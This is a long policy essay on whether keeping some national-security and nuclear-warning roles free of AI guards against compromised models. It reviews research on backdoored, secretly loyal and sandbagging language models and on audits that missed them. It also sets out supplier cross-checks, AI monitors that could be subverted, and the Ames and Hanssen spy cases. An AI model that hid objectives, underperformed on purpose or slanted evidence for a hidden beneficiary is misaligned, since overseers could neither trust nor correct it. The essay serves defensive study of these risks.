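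Even with access to the model's weights, inspectors may have trouble knowing what to look for. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch languages. It compared the ten internal components most involved in recognising the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. Between three and six were the same, depending on the model's size. Because the backdoor used much of the same machinery as normal language choice, an inspector could not expect to find a separate part that did not belong.

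Monitoring a model's internal signals while it runs might still help. In similar language-switching models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found signals that appeared reliably when a prompt contained the trigger. A monitor could watch for those signals and stop the model before it acted. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and an agency would have to find the right signals without knowing them. Switching off many of the signals also failed to stop the behaviour, so being able to detect a trigger doesn't mean being able to disable it.

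### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Some audits look for the purpose behind a model's behaviour instead of a particular trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Most outside auditors have the same limited access.

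The experiment shows that people can uncover a model's concealed objective without knowing it in advance. The teams that succeeded had both the weights and the data, so it is harder to tell how much each kind of access contributed. The experiment also used only one model, which did have a concealed objective, so it did not measure how often the same teams would have wrongly reported one in a sound model.

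*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that included sound models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations gave auditors five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse in tests than they could. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would typically get two or three right.

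With one audit team and so few models, the result gives no reliable error rate. The opposing team built these models to fool the auditors, but an intelligence service that planted a fault would also try to fool them. False alarms matter too, since an agency that keeps rejecting sound tools may start to ignore its auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger sample of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses about the behaviour per audit. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used another AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools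 was 22.2%.

Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some behaviours but did worse overall than the best methods of questioning. One group of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. In one version, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 14 of 16 with a tool that put the model's internal activity into words. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped detect this favouritism. The investigator found it by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

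These results are consistent with the 2025 experiment, because the teams that succeeded there also had the training data, which the AI investigator lacked. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator, and a stronger one would probably find more. But they trained each behaviour into its model deliberately and narrowly, and they warn that goals that arise more diffusely could be harder to find.

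Such success rates would give an agency useful evidence, though not certainty. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is compromised, and its audit catches 58% of compromised models and never flags a sound one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.85%. That might be good enough for a tool that drafts routine reports. For a launch warning, the agency would want another safeguard between the model and the decision.

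### Removing a fault without finding it

An institution may not need to know whether a model is compromised if it can make the fault harmless. Taylor and colleagues tested this on sandbagging models, which hold back their ability in tests. Training such a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. An agency could give every model this training, whether or not it is compromised. But the agency would need correct answers to the same kind of question, because training on other tasks did not work. The method also addresses only sandbagging, and nobody has shown that it would remove an unknown trigger or a loyalty.

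Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to each input, which can disrupt a trigger that depends on exact details. A warning centre might do this to its radar data. The method works only if the trigger is a small change to the input, and an attacker who knew about the defence could choose a larger one. Making the random changes larger to compensate would make the model perform worse.

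IAPS recommends combining several protections: securing the developer's systems, auditing the training data and the model, and monitoring the model in use. It considers all of them underdeveloped.

### Are secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidental goals?

Some researchers argue that secret loyalties are easier to deal with than unintended goals. To plant a secret loyalty, someone has to get far enough into a developer's systems or data, and one attacker is unlikely to manage that at every developer. Unintended goals could appear in several developers' models at once if their training methods are similar. Catching a planted loyalty may also expose the attacker, whom the developer can then shut out before training a replacement model. After finding an unintended goal, the developer might repeat the training and get another one.

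A secret loyalty also needs a beneficiary, and defenders can list the likely ones, such as leaders of rival states, senior officials at home, and executives and technical staff at AI companies. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, says that this gives defenders a starting point that they lack when an AI develops goals by accident.

Auditors could then test each name. They might write a file of evidence that a head of government had broken sanctions, make thirty copies that differed only in the leader's name, and ask the model how strong the evidence was in each. If it called the evidence strong for 29 leaders and weak for one, they would investigate.

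An odd result could have an innocent cause, since models pick up ordinary opinions about famous people from their training text. A normal result would not rule out a planted loyalty, because the loyalty might appear only when a password is given, the beneficiary might be missing from the list, or the model might recognise the test. Auditors without access to a model's internal workings have already missed some planted loyalties.

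The argument also leaves out that someone planting a loyalty can study the published tests first and design the loyalty to get past them, whereas an accidental goal isn't designed to pass any test. So the comparison gives a good reason to check models against one another and to test for loyalty to named beneficiaries, but only a weak reason to trust a model that has passed.

### A cross-check between three suppliers

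If one attacker is unlikely to reach every developer, an agency can buy models from several and compare them. Take the earlier example of forty reports about troops near a border, one of which says that the army has moved blood supplies to field hospitals. The agency could proceed like this:

1. It gives the original reports to models from suppliers A, B and C, running on separate systems.
2. Each model lists the reports that suggest an invasion, without seeing the other lists.
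3. A simple program compares the lists.
4. An analyst reads every report that some models listed and others left out.

If A's model is secretly loyal to the country whose troops are moving, it may leave out the report about blood supplies. The other two models list it, so the analyst reads it even if nobody suspects A.

Suppose each model has a 2% chance of being loyal to that country. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are loyal to it is 1 in 125,000. But the models would often disagree even without sabotage. If each uncompromised model overlooks an important report 5% of the time, at least one of the three will overlook it about 14% of the time. A disagreement is poor evidence that a model is compromised, but it gives the analyst a good reason to read the report.

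The figure of 1 in 125,000 is right only if each model's risk of being compromised is independent of the others'. AI developers train on much of the same public text, so poisoned material like that in the DeepSeek case could reach all three models. If half of each model's 2% risk came from a cause that affected all three at once, the chance that all three were compromised would be about 1%, so buying two more models would only halve the risk.

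The models could also share infrastructure. One contractor's software might select the reports sent to all three, and someone who controlled that software could remove the report about blood supplies before it reached them. All three lists would then agree, making the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. To prevent this, the agency would need to collect and deliver the reports through separate systems, which costs more than buying three models.

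A flaw shared by all three models would have a similar effect. An instruction hidden in one of the forty reports might mislead them all. If similar training gave them the same unintended goal, they might all leave out the same evidence. An analyst who read the original reports without AI could catch either problem, but could not detect that a report had never arrived.

The comparison also becomes less useful if one developer gets far ahead of the others. The agency would expect the best model to notice things the others missed, and might dismiss the other models' objections as mistakes. Weaker models could still help with the border reports, because an analyst can easily see why the blood supplies matter once someone points them out, but they would be little help with a faint radar signal that only the best model could interpret.

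These problems affect some institutions more than others. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025. The Pentagon therefore probably has enough suppliers to compare several models. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends comparing models, but says the cost may make this impractical for lower-risk work. An agency could reserve these comparisons for the few assessments that might start a war.

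### Who audits the auditor?

The best audits need access to a model's weights and training data, which developers are reluctant to give to outsiders. US government agencies are in a stronger position to ask for this access, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that every institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models for secret loyalties belongs to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's AI centre, the National Security Agency and the military have good reasons to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the administration they serve.

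The same administration has a lot of influence over developers. It awards their government contracts, decides on export licences for advanced chips, enforces competition law and controls which products agencies may buy. It might never need to ask for a favourable model, because companies that depend on a government learn to anticipate what it wants. An evaluator who can study a model closely enough to find a hidden loyalty is also well placed to influence how the model behaves.

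The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control, either in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar independence. It would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, and would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible. In the meantime, independent researchers could start auditing commercial models, which congressional offices also use.

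The objection is about incentives, and the Foundation offers no evidence that any administration has built a hidden loyalty into a model. Its remedy would still be a worthwhile precaution, because a second evaluator would make it harder for one office to hide a bad result. Testing models inside a nuclear command would be more difficult. The evaluator would need cleared staff, realistic secret data and access to the version in use, and the executive could obstruct all of these. Congress has its own political interests, so the evaluator would also need protection from the majority party.

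Barring AI from a post would not remove this conflict of interest. An administration that wanted a loyal model might also want a loyal officer, and it has a say in who gets the job.

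## Are people a smaller insider risk than AI tools?

Removing AI from a post gives more power to the person who holds it. A foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or deceive that person, and some people turn against their employer without outside encouragement. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), a study of nuclear security, reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody knew the material was missing, so Bunn and Sagan think insiders probably took that too. Given this record, it is far from obvious that a person is safer than an AI tool.

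### Malicious, coerced and unwitting insiders

A malicious insider chooses to do harm, perhaps for money, revenge or a cause. A coerced insider is forced to do it, for example by a foreign intelligence service that threatens relatives abroad. An unwitting insider does harm by mistake, for example by acting on a forged message. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* quotes the American government's definition, which covers anyone who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm national security.

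Taking away an officer's AI tool mainly reduces unwitting harm, because it removes one possible source of false information. It does not make a malicious officer loyal or protect a coerced one from threats. It may even help these officers if the tool would have left a record of what they did.

Vetting before hiring also offers limited protection against malicious insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper that applies personnel security methods to AI, says that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. An honest answer at a job interview may no longer be true twenty years later.

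### Nine years of Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He knew the names of nearly all the Soviet officials secretly helping the agency through his job in the division that ran Soviet operations. At least ten of the agency's sources died because of him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes earlier chances to catch him.

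| Date | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | Routine polygraph | Ames reacted when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried that one might try during his next posting, and he passed. |
| November 1989 | Report from a colleague | The colleague said he was living beyond his means. An investigator found that he had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage, but then left for a two-month course and moved on to other leads. |
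| April 1991 | Background reinvestigation | Colleagues described his spending and careless security. The officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence concern. |
| April 1991 | Second polygraph | He showed signs of deception about foreign contacts. Four days later a different examiner passed him. |
| August 1992 | Bank records | Investigators matched his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. |

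A polygraph records physical reactions, such as changes in breathing and pulse, while someone answers questions. Ames beat it without drugs or any special technique. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had advised him to relax, and he tried to be calm and cooperative. Passing the 1991 test did more harm than not taking it would have, because it made the investigators less suspicious of a man who earned under $70,000 a year and had paid cash for his house.

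The evidence that finally exposed him had been available since 1986. For most of that time, the CIA had one junior investigator following up every lead about its own employees.

### Robert Hanssen and the logs nobody read

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly against Soviet spies, sold secrets to Moscow during three periods between November 1979 and his arrest in February 2001. The FBI carried out so few checks on him that his case is hardly evidence that its checks failed. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a detailed account of his finances. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, twenty years after he joined. He kept some of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

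In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor did not follow up. Later, Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system could log these searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after someone had made an allegation.

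The FBI knew there was a spy, but it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. Senior managers who doubted the case often deferred to the staff running it.

Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought he was very likely to be caught. He named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have deterred him. A presidential order already required such disclosures, but the FBI had not complied with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*.

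Reform was slow even after his arrest. The FBI began giving its staff regular polygraphs, but in 2018 the inspector general found that employees who had failed them still had access to classified information, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Unresolved results took an average of 357 days to settle, according to HSToday.

These cases do not show how often vetting fails, because both men were extreme examples and nobody can count the people vetting kept out or the spies it never found. They do suggest that institutions get much less protection than their formal safeguards should provide, since ordinary bank records or search logs could have exposed either man years earlier.

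### Trusting people who have passed a test

Bunn and Sagan warn organisations against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem. Both inquiries found versions of that mistake. The Senate committee wrote that once an officer had completed training, a polygraph and an overseas posting, the CIA's operations directorate treated them as a "member of the club" and nobody questioned their fitness again. The inspector general said that the FBI had simply trusted its employees to stay loyal throughout their careers.

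This trust affected what supervisors wrote down. Ames drank heavily, broke security rules and once left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, yet he never received an official reprimand in 31 years. Hanssen's colleagues knew that he mishandled secrets, and one unit informally tried to restrict what he could see. Almost none of this reached his security file, so nobody could see the whole pattern.

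An institution could make the same mistake with an AI model if it tested the model thoroughly before deployment and then stopped asking whether it was sound. Staff in different offices might each notice one strange answer and tell nobody. Colleagues might also trust a person in an unassisted role too much because they see the post itself as proof of reliability.

### What a two-person rule can stop

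Institutions do not rely only on finding disloyal people. A two-person rule limits what one of them can do. A simplified version for launching a missile might work like this:

1. An order arrives with a secret code.
2. Two officers each compare the code with a copy that the other cannot alter.
3. If both find that it matches, each turns a separate key. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.
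4. If either officer refuses, that crew cannot launch the missile.

The two-person rule stops one officer who has accepted a bribe, given in to a threat or lost touch with reality. It can also catch an honest mistake in reading the code. To get around it, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit two officers and get them onto the same shift, and either of them might report the approach.

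The rule fails if the officers collude. Two friends might share a grievance, or a commander planning a coup might choose a crew personally loyal to him. Deference can also defeat the rule, even when both officers are loyal. A junior officer may assume that a senior one has read the code correctly, while the senior officer relies on the junior to catch mistakes. Skitka found that pairs of students missed about as many events as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that a second person will always check.

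Two loyal and careful officers can still launch a missile because of a false alarm. The code shows only that the order came from someone with the authority to give it, not why they gave it. If a compromised AI system convinced the president that an attack was under way, the order would be genuine and both officers would have a duty to obey it. To guard against this, the command needs independent evidence earlier, when officers are deciding whether the warning is real.

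The rule also gives each officer a veto. One disloyal officer could use it to block a legitimate order, so a command needs more than one crew able to carry out each order. And the rule protects only steps designed to require two people. Ames, for example, carried shopping bags full of classified documents out of his office in Rome by himself.

In intelligence work, an analyst who works without AI and judges separate evidence before seeing the AI-assisted assessment acts as this kind of second person. That analyst has less opportunity to defer to a colleague or believe the same false report.

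### People and AI models as insiders

Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders point by point. The comparison works better for some characteristics than for others.

| | A person | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually what one job requires, though it tends to grow over a career | Often large collections of files, because its job is to process them |
| Speed | Can read or copy only so much in a day | Can search thousands of documents in minutes |
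| Copies | One | As many as the institution chooses to run |
| Motive | Money, grievance, fear, belief or excitement | An aim that came from tampering, a hidden instruction or training |
| Deterrence | Prison and disgrace frighten many people | Punishment has no known effect on the model, but may deter someone from tampering with it |
| Vetting | Finances, past conduct and interviews | Technical tests, and records of how the developer made it |
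| Traceability | Witnesses, bank records and computer logs | A record of each input and output, if nobody can alter the record |

Several methods for managing human insiders have rough equivalents for AI. A developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results resembles a CV, and monitoring a model at work resembles monitoring staff after they are hired. Other methods do not carry over. A model has no debts or criminal friends to investigate, for example. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer say that the warning signs of an AI insider are even less clear than those of a human one, and they predict that AI insiders will be harder to find.

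In some ways, though, a model is easier to investigate than a person. An institution can keep an exact copy and test it on thousands of slight variations of the same question. The CIA could not rerun Ames's 1985 decision to spy for money under different conditions. After an incident, investigators can also examine what the model received and produced, if someone kept a full record. The FBI, by contrast, could not establish which of its employees had known about two Soviet sources who were arrested and later executed.

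Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants the US government to treat misaligned AI (AI with goals its developer did not intend) as an insider risk. Most of the government's existing rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with the same access. Apollo recommends testing each model in conditions like those of its intended job, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour would end its access. Apollo cites 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR as evidence that models may exceed their authority, and notes that some anomalous behaviour has occurred outside tests. It also says misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave the same way in real use.

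These are sensible proposals. But Apollo also calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, which overlooks how many copies of a model can work at once. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has over 1.3 million users, by Apollo's count, so a compromised model there could be present in far more people's work than any human insider.

### One disloyal analyst or two thousand affected desks

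Suppose an agency has 2,000 analysts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The agency should expect two disloyal analysts, and there is about an 86% chance that it has at least one.

Now suppose that all 2,000 analysts are loyal but use the same AI model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised. The expected number of affected desks is again two, but there is a 99.9% chance that no desks are affected and a 0.1% chance that all of them are.

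The agency can probably survive two disloyal analysts. They may leak very damaging secrets, but if they slant a report, colleagues who know the subject can object. If one model slants everyone's work the same way, the colleagues who should object have also read its summaries, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The agency would face human traitors far more often than compromised models, but it would find it much harder to recover from a compromised model.

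The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The contrast also depends on people being disloyal for separate reasons, which is not always true. Soldiers may join a coup together, and a leader can fill an office with followers. Even unrelated traitors can help the same adversary. In June 1985 Ames gave the KGB the names of two of its officers secretly working for the FBI, and in October Hanssen confirmed the names. As far as the inquiries found, neither man had recruited the other, but Moscow was paying both of them for about six years.

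One person can also do widespread damage if the job gives broad access. Ames acted alone and still betrayed almost all of the CIA's network of Soviet agents. A role without AI assistance should therefore give access to as few secrets as the work allows.

A fault in an AI tool may also stay local. For example, an instruction hidden in a document might affect only the analyst who asks the tool to summarize it. The risk of shared failure is greatest when the whole institution uses a model that someone has tampered with or that training left with an unintended goal.

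A compromised model might even help an adversary recruit people. Martin and Mercer warn that someone could use an AI system to study activity inside an organisation and advise outsiders on how to manipulate its staff. A foreign intelligence service could use a model that reads personnel files to find an officer with gambling debts. Keeping AI out of that officer's own work would offer little protection if AI used elsewhere had identified the officer as a target for blackmail.

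An officer who works without AI can add protection even if people are no more trustworthy than models, as long as the same adversary is unlikely to control both. But the officer has to be an additional check. If the officer is the only check, the institution has replaced the risk of a compromised model with the risk of a compromised person.

### Using AI to watch the staff

AI might also reduce the danger from human insiders. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an essay about protecting AI laboratories, proposes that an AI system check every command employees type. It would block the most suspicious commands and send others to a person for review. The essay also suggests "trust displacement", in which AI takes over a dangerous task so that employees no longer need the access that task requires. For instance, a system administrator would describe a change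 in plain English, and the AI system would make it.

Monitoring of this kind might well have caught Hanssen, because an FBI agent has little innocent reason to keep searching secret files for his own address. A simple program could have flagged these searches too, if anyone at the FBI had been checking. AI's advantage is that it could look into many less obvious signs without hundreds of extra investigators.

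It would also produce false alarms. Suppose 5 of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies, and a monitor flags 80% of the spies and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4 spies and about 100 innocent people. An agency with only one investigator, as the CIA had, could not deal with them properly. After Ames's arrest, the FBI's leaders rejected random polygraphs largely because they feared false positives.

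Even an imperfect monitor could deter people. The essay points out that a spy who might succeed on the hundredth attempt is in trouble if the monitor catches the first. Hanssen's remark about the risk of detection suggests that this threat would have mattered to him. The essay treats the overall effect as much less certain. A reader commented that many organisations do not collect the records a monitor would need, and that employees can avoid a closely watched program by using another.

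The essay assumes that the institution can trust the monitoring system, but the institution cannot take this for granted when the danger is a compromised AI tool. Trust displacement is especially risky. If a laboratory moves access from fifty administrators to one AI model, it removes fifty opportunities for betrayal, but tampering with that model could then affect everything.

Another comment describes a hypothetical case in which subverted monitors delete messages about an attack and fabricate evidence against an employee who notices it. Nobody in that institution could easily prove what had happened, because investigators would rely on the monitors' records. The scenario is speculative, but a person who controlled the monitors could do much the same by exempting friends and having them flag rivals.

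Some insiders have worked in or near the offices meant to catch them. In October 1990 the CIA moved Ames to its Counterintelligence Center, although people there knew of questions about his wealth. Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers at the FBI, then avoided suspicion by reporting the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security. Either man might have been considered for a job helping to run an AI monitor.

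An institution that uses an AI monitor should divide control over it. The office that sets the monitor's rules should not be the only one to receive its alerts, and a separate computer should store the original activity logs where neither the monitor nor its administrators can change them. Comparing models from different suppliers, which Martin and Mercer also recommend, would help too. A small team could also read some of the original logs without AI and compare its findings with the monitor's alerts. The team could cover only a fraction of the staff, so it should always include the people who run the monitor and choose the rest at random.

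## Can a role really be kept free of AI?

A person who reviews warnings or security logs without AI provides an independent check only if AI has not shaped the work in some other way. An AI system may have chosen the evidence they see. They may use an AI tool against the rules or without knowing it. They may also have lost some of the skill the role requires after years of working with AI in earlier posts.

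### How a missile warning reaches the president

The United States detects attacks and transmits nuclear orders through a network called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which contains more than 200 separate systems. Much of it is secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, used public documents to describe how it works. In simplified form, a warning moves through these steps:

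1. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track objects in flight.
2. Signal-processing software searches the data for patterns that match a missile.
3. If the readings pass preset thresholds, and at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, the system alerts the command centres.
4. Software combines the tracks, calculates where and when each missile will land, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine.
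5. Senior officials confer, review the combined data and check it against other sources.
6. Decision software sets out possible responses and their consequences.
7. The president decides.

Some of these steps already involve AI, and officials or analysts expect it in others.

| Step | Public evidence of AI | What people at later steps might never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Algorithms in use, though not necessarily AI | The radar's software took a real warhead for something else |
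| Signal processing | In use, according to specialists; newer machine-learning software was in development in 2024 | The software removed a real missile as a false track |
| Alert | Fixed thresholds, which do not need AI | One kind of sensor reported a missile and the other did not |
| Assessment | Older AI in use; newer tools planned | The software failed to connect an important intelligence report with the tracks |
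| Conference | None reported in the conference itself | Part of the briefing began as AI output |
| Options | Decision software in use; AI recommendations only proposed | The software left out a possible response |
| President | Official policy reserves the decision for a person | Any of the above |

Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), but published accounts differ on how far newer AI has spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some from government, who broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signal processing. They counted both "classic AI", which follows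 rules that people wrote, and models that learn from data. Someone could sabotage either kind, but engineers can read the rules in classic AI.

A few months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, may have meant only the newer kind of AI. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". That sounds like a plan to bring AI close to the nuclear decision, even if people keep the final say.

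Saltini and her colleagues think it highly likely that the most advanced AI is already entering the network. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the warning system. They also expect AI in a new naval data link, although the company developing it does not mention AI. Cotton's statements are better evidence of what the command wants, but not of what it has installed.

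### False alarms and missing missiles

Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that human operators still interpret the warnings. How much they can correct depends on what the software has already done to the evidence.

Radar data that reaches the command centre by a separate route can expose false missiles in the satellite data, as it did for Petrov. The alarm also brings senior people together to look for a mistake.

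A missile hidden by software is harder to notice than a false alarm. Suppose someone has tampered with the software that processes satellite data so that it hides five real missiles. It raises no alarm, so nobody holds a conference or looks for the error. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether the object is likely to be a missile. Sound software of this kind would spare officers many false alarms, but a compromised version could discard a real missile in the same way, and the officers' screens would look the same.

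Requiring both kinds of sensor to detect an attack protects much better against false alarms than against failing to detect real missiles. An adversary has to deceive both the satellites and the radars to create a false alarm, but may need to corrupt the data from only one of them to prevent an automatic alert. Officers watching the other sensor's display might still notice the missiles, so the command should let them see the data from each sensor even when the two disagree.

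Combining the data too early could weaken the requirement. If one AI model cleans up the satellite and radar data before anyone compares them, the two reports are no longer independent, even though they come from independent sensors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for tools that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could add to the existing comparison without replacing it, but it would be dangerous if sensor data reached the officers only through the tool.

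Participants in the Federation's workshop placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. This ranking makes some sense for accidental errors, because people at later steps have a chance to catch them. It is less convincing for a compromised tool, because evidence lost at an early step is harder to recover than a bad recommendation at a late step is to correct. Officials can at least read and question the recommendation.

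### Intelligence that arrives before the alarm

Officers judge an alarm partly by what they already believe about the other country. Petrov doubted an alarm showing five missiles because he expected a real attack to be much larger. If analysts had spent the previous month reporting that a small surprise strike was likely, he might have believed the alarm.

AI is entering this earlier work faster than it is entering the launch system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that at the Pentagon nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project and a centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examines how governments could use AI to anticipate geopolitical events. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear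 War Machine* describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" systems, which try to predict a nuclear launch and find ways to prevent one. Senior American officers foresee a key role for AI in the command system of the Golden Dome missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

All of these tools could affect what a president hears before deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, though none of them would make that decision. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the systems around the nuclear network. He warns that leaders may not know AI is shaping their view of events, and that in a real crisis they may have no time to ask.

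A ban at the last step therefore misses AI used earlier in the process. The ban in the Senate's draft defence bill covers the decision to launch. The policy Congress adopted in the fiscal 2025 defence act concerns weapon safeguards, the checking of orders and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. Neither covers an AI-written intelligence report that reaches the White House two weeks before that decision. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call such software a neglected source of military risk and note that it is already shaping lethal decisions.

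Senator Gillibrand's bill would cover earlier work, and Liang describes its rule on nuclear targeting as a ban. But Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) says the bill's organising principle is that AI may support but not replace human judgment in high-consequence decisions. If so, a person would have to choose the targets but could still use AI-written material to do so.

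### Labels of origin

Shanahan thinks national security leaders should at least require people to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He adds that AI output produced for other purposes can enter nuclear planning without attribution.

Even if AI helped to write only one intelligence report in five, an analyst who never used an AI tool would almost certainly still depend on one. Suppose each report draws on five earlier ones. A new report then has a 67% chance of drawing directly on at least one AI-assisted report. If those five reports each drew on another five, the chance that AI helped with at least one of the thirty is 99.9%. This assumes that the reports share no sources and that AI use is spread among them at random.

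A label showing only that AI had contributed would therefore appear on nearly everything, and readers would learn to ignore it. A more useful label would separate small jobs, such as correcting spelling, from jobs that can change a conclusion, such as choosing which intercepts to translate. It would also need to stay with the information when someone quoted or rewrote it. Otherwise an analyst could write a report from an AI summary, and the report would look like purely human work.

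Labels can't show what an AI system left out. If the system passed on forty intercepts out of 10,000, the agency would still need someone to search the other 9,960, even if the forty were labeled accurately.

### Why raw data is not enough in a warning centre

An analyst can work from the original evidence if there is a week to read it. A missile-warning officer has only a few minutes and depends on software to turn radar echoes into tracks, because a person cannot read the raw echoes by eye.

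A more realistic goal is a second display that depends on simple software, with fixed rules that engineers could read line by line. The display would run on separate computers and show the satellite and radar tracks before any AI model had removed, combined or ranked them. An officer using this display would have automation but no AI, which is probably as close as a warning centre can get to an unassisted role with independent inputs.

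The display would also show more false tracks, since removing those is one purpose of the newer software. The command could limit this problem by having a second officer look for disagreements between the two displays. If the AI-assisted display was empty and the simple one showed five missiles on both satellite and radar, that officer could report the specific discrepancy.

This arrangement would not protect against tampering with the satellites or radars themselves, or with the intelligence that shapes how officers interpret the tracks. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, the present head of Strategic Command, says the country must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. Protecting that information is a much larger task than guarding the final decision.

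### Unapproved tools and ordinary software

Even with clean inputs, a person in an unassisted role may use AI anyway. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for at least two days before the department moved to block it. A year later, Politico reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were not classified, and automated security systems flagged the uploads.

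In the CISA case, the acting head had obtained permission to use ChatGPT when it was blocked for most of the department's other staff, and the agency described his use as short and limited. This suggests that a restriction can fail through an exception for a senior person. In both cases, people used official networks, where the institution could see them. Neither case shows how common unapproved use is, and the most careful rule-breakers would use their own phones.

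People have a reason to break such a rule, because AI tools often make the work faster and better. An analyst who has one day to do three days' reading will be tempted to use them. Managers may prefer not to ask how the work got done so quickly.

AI can also enter a role through ordinary software, without anyone deciding that the role should use it. A search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results, an email program may summarise a message before the officer opens it, and a word processor may offer to finish a sentence. Even this last feature could influence the officer, since people in the experiments with biased writing assistants changed their opinions without noticing. A background paper for the Federation's workshop warns that AI "may blend by default" with core nuclear systems as computing comes to depend on it.

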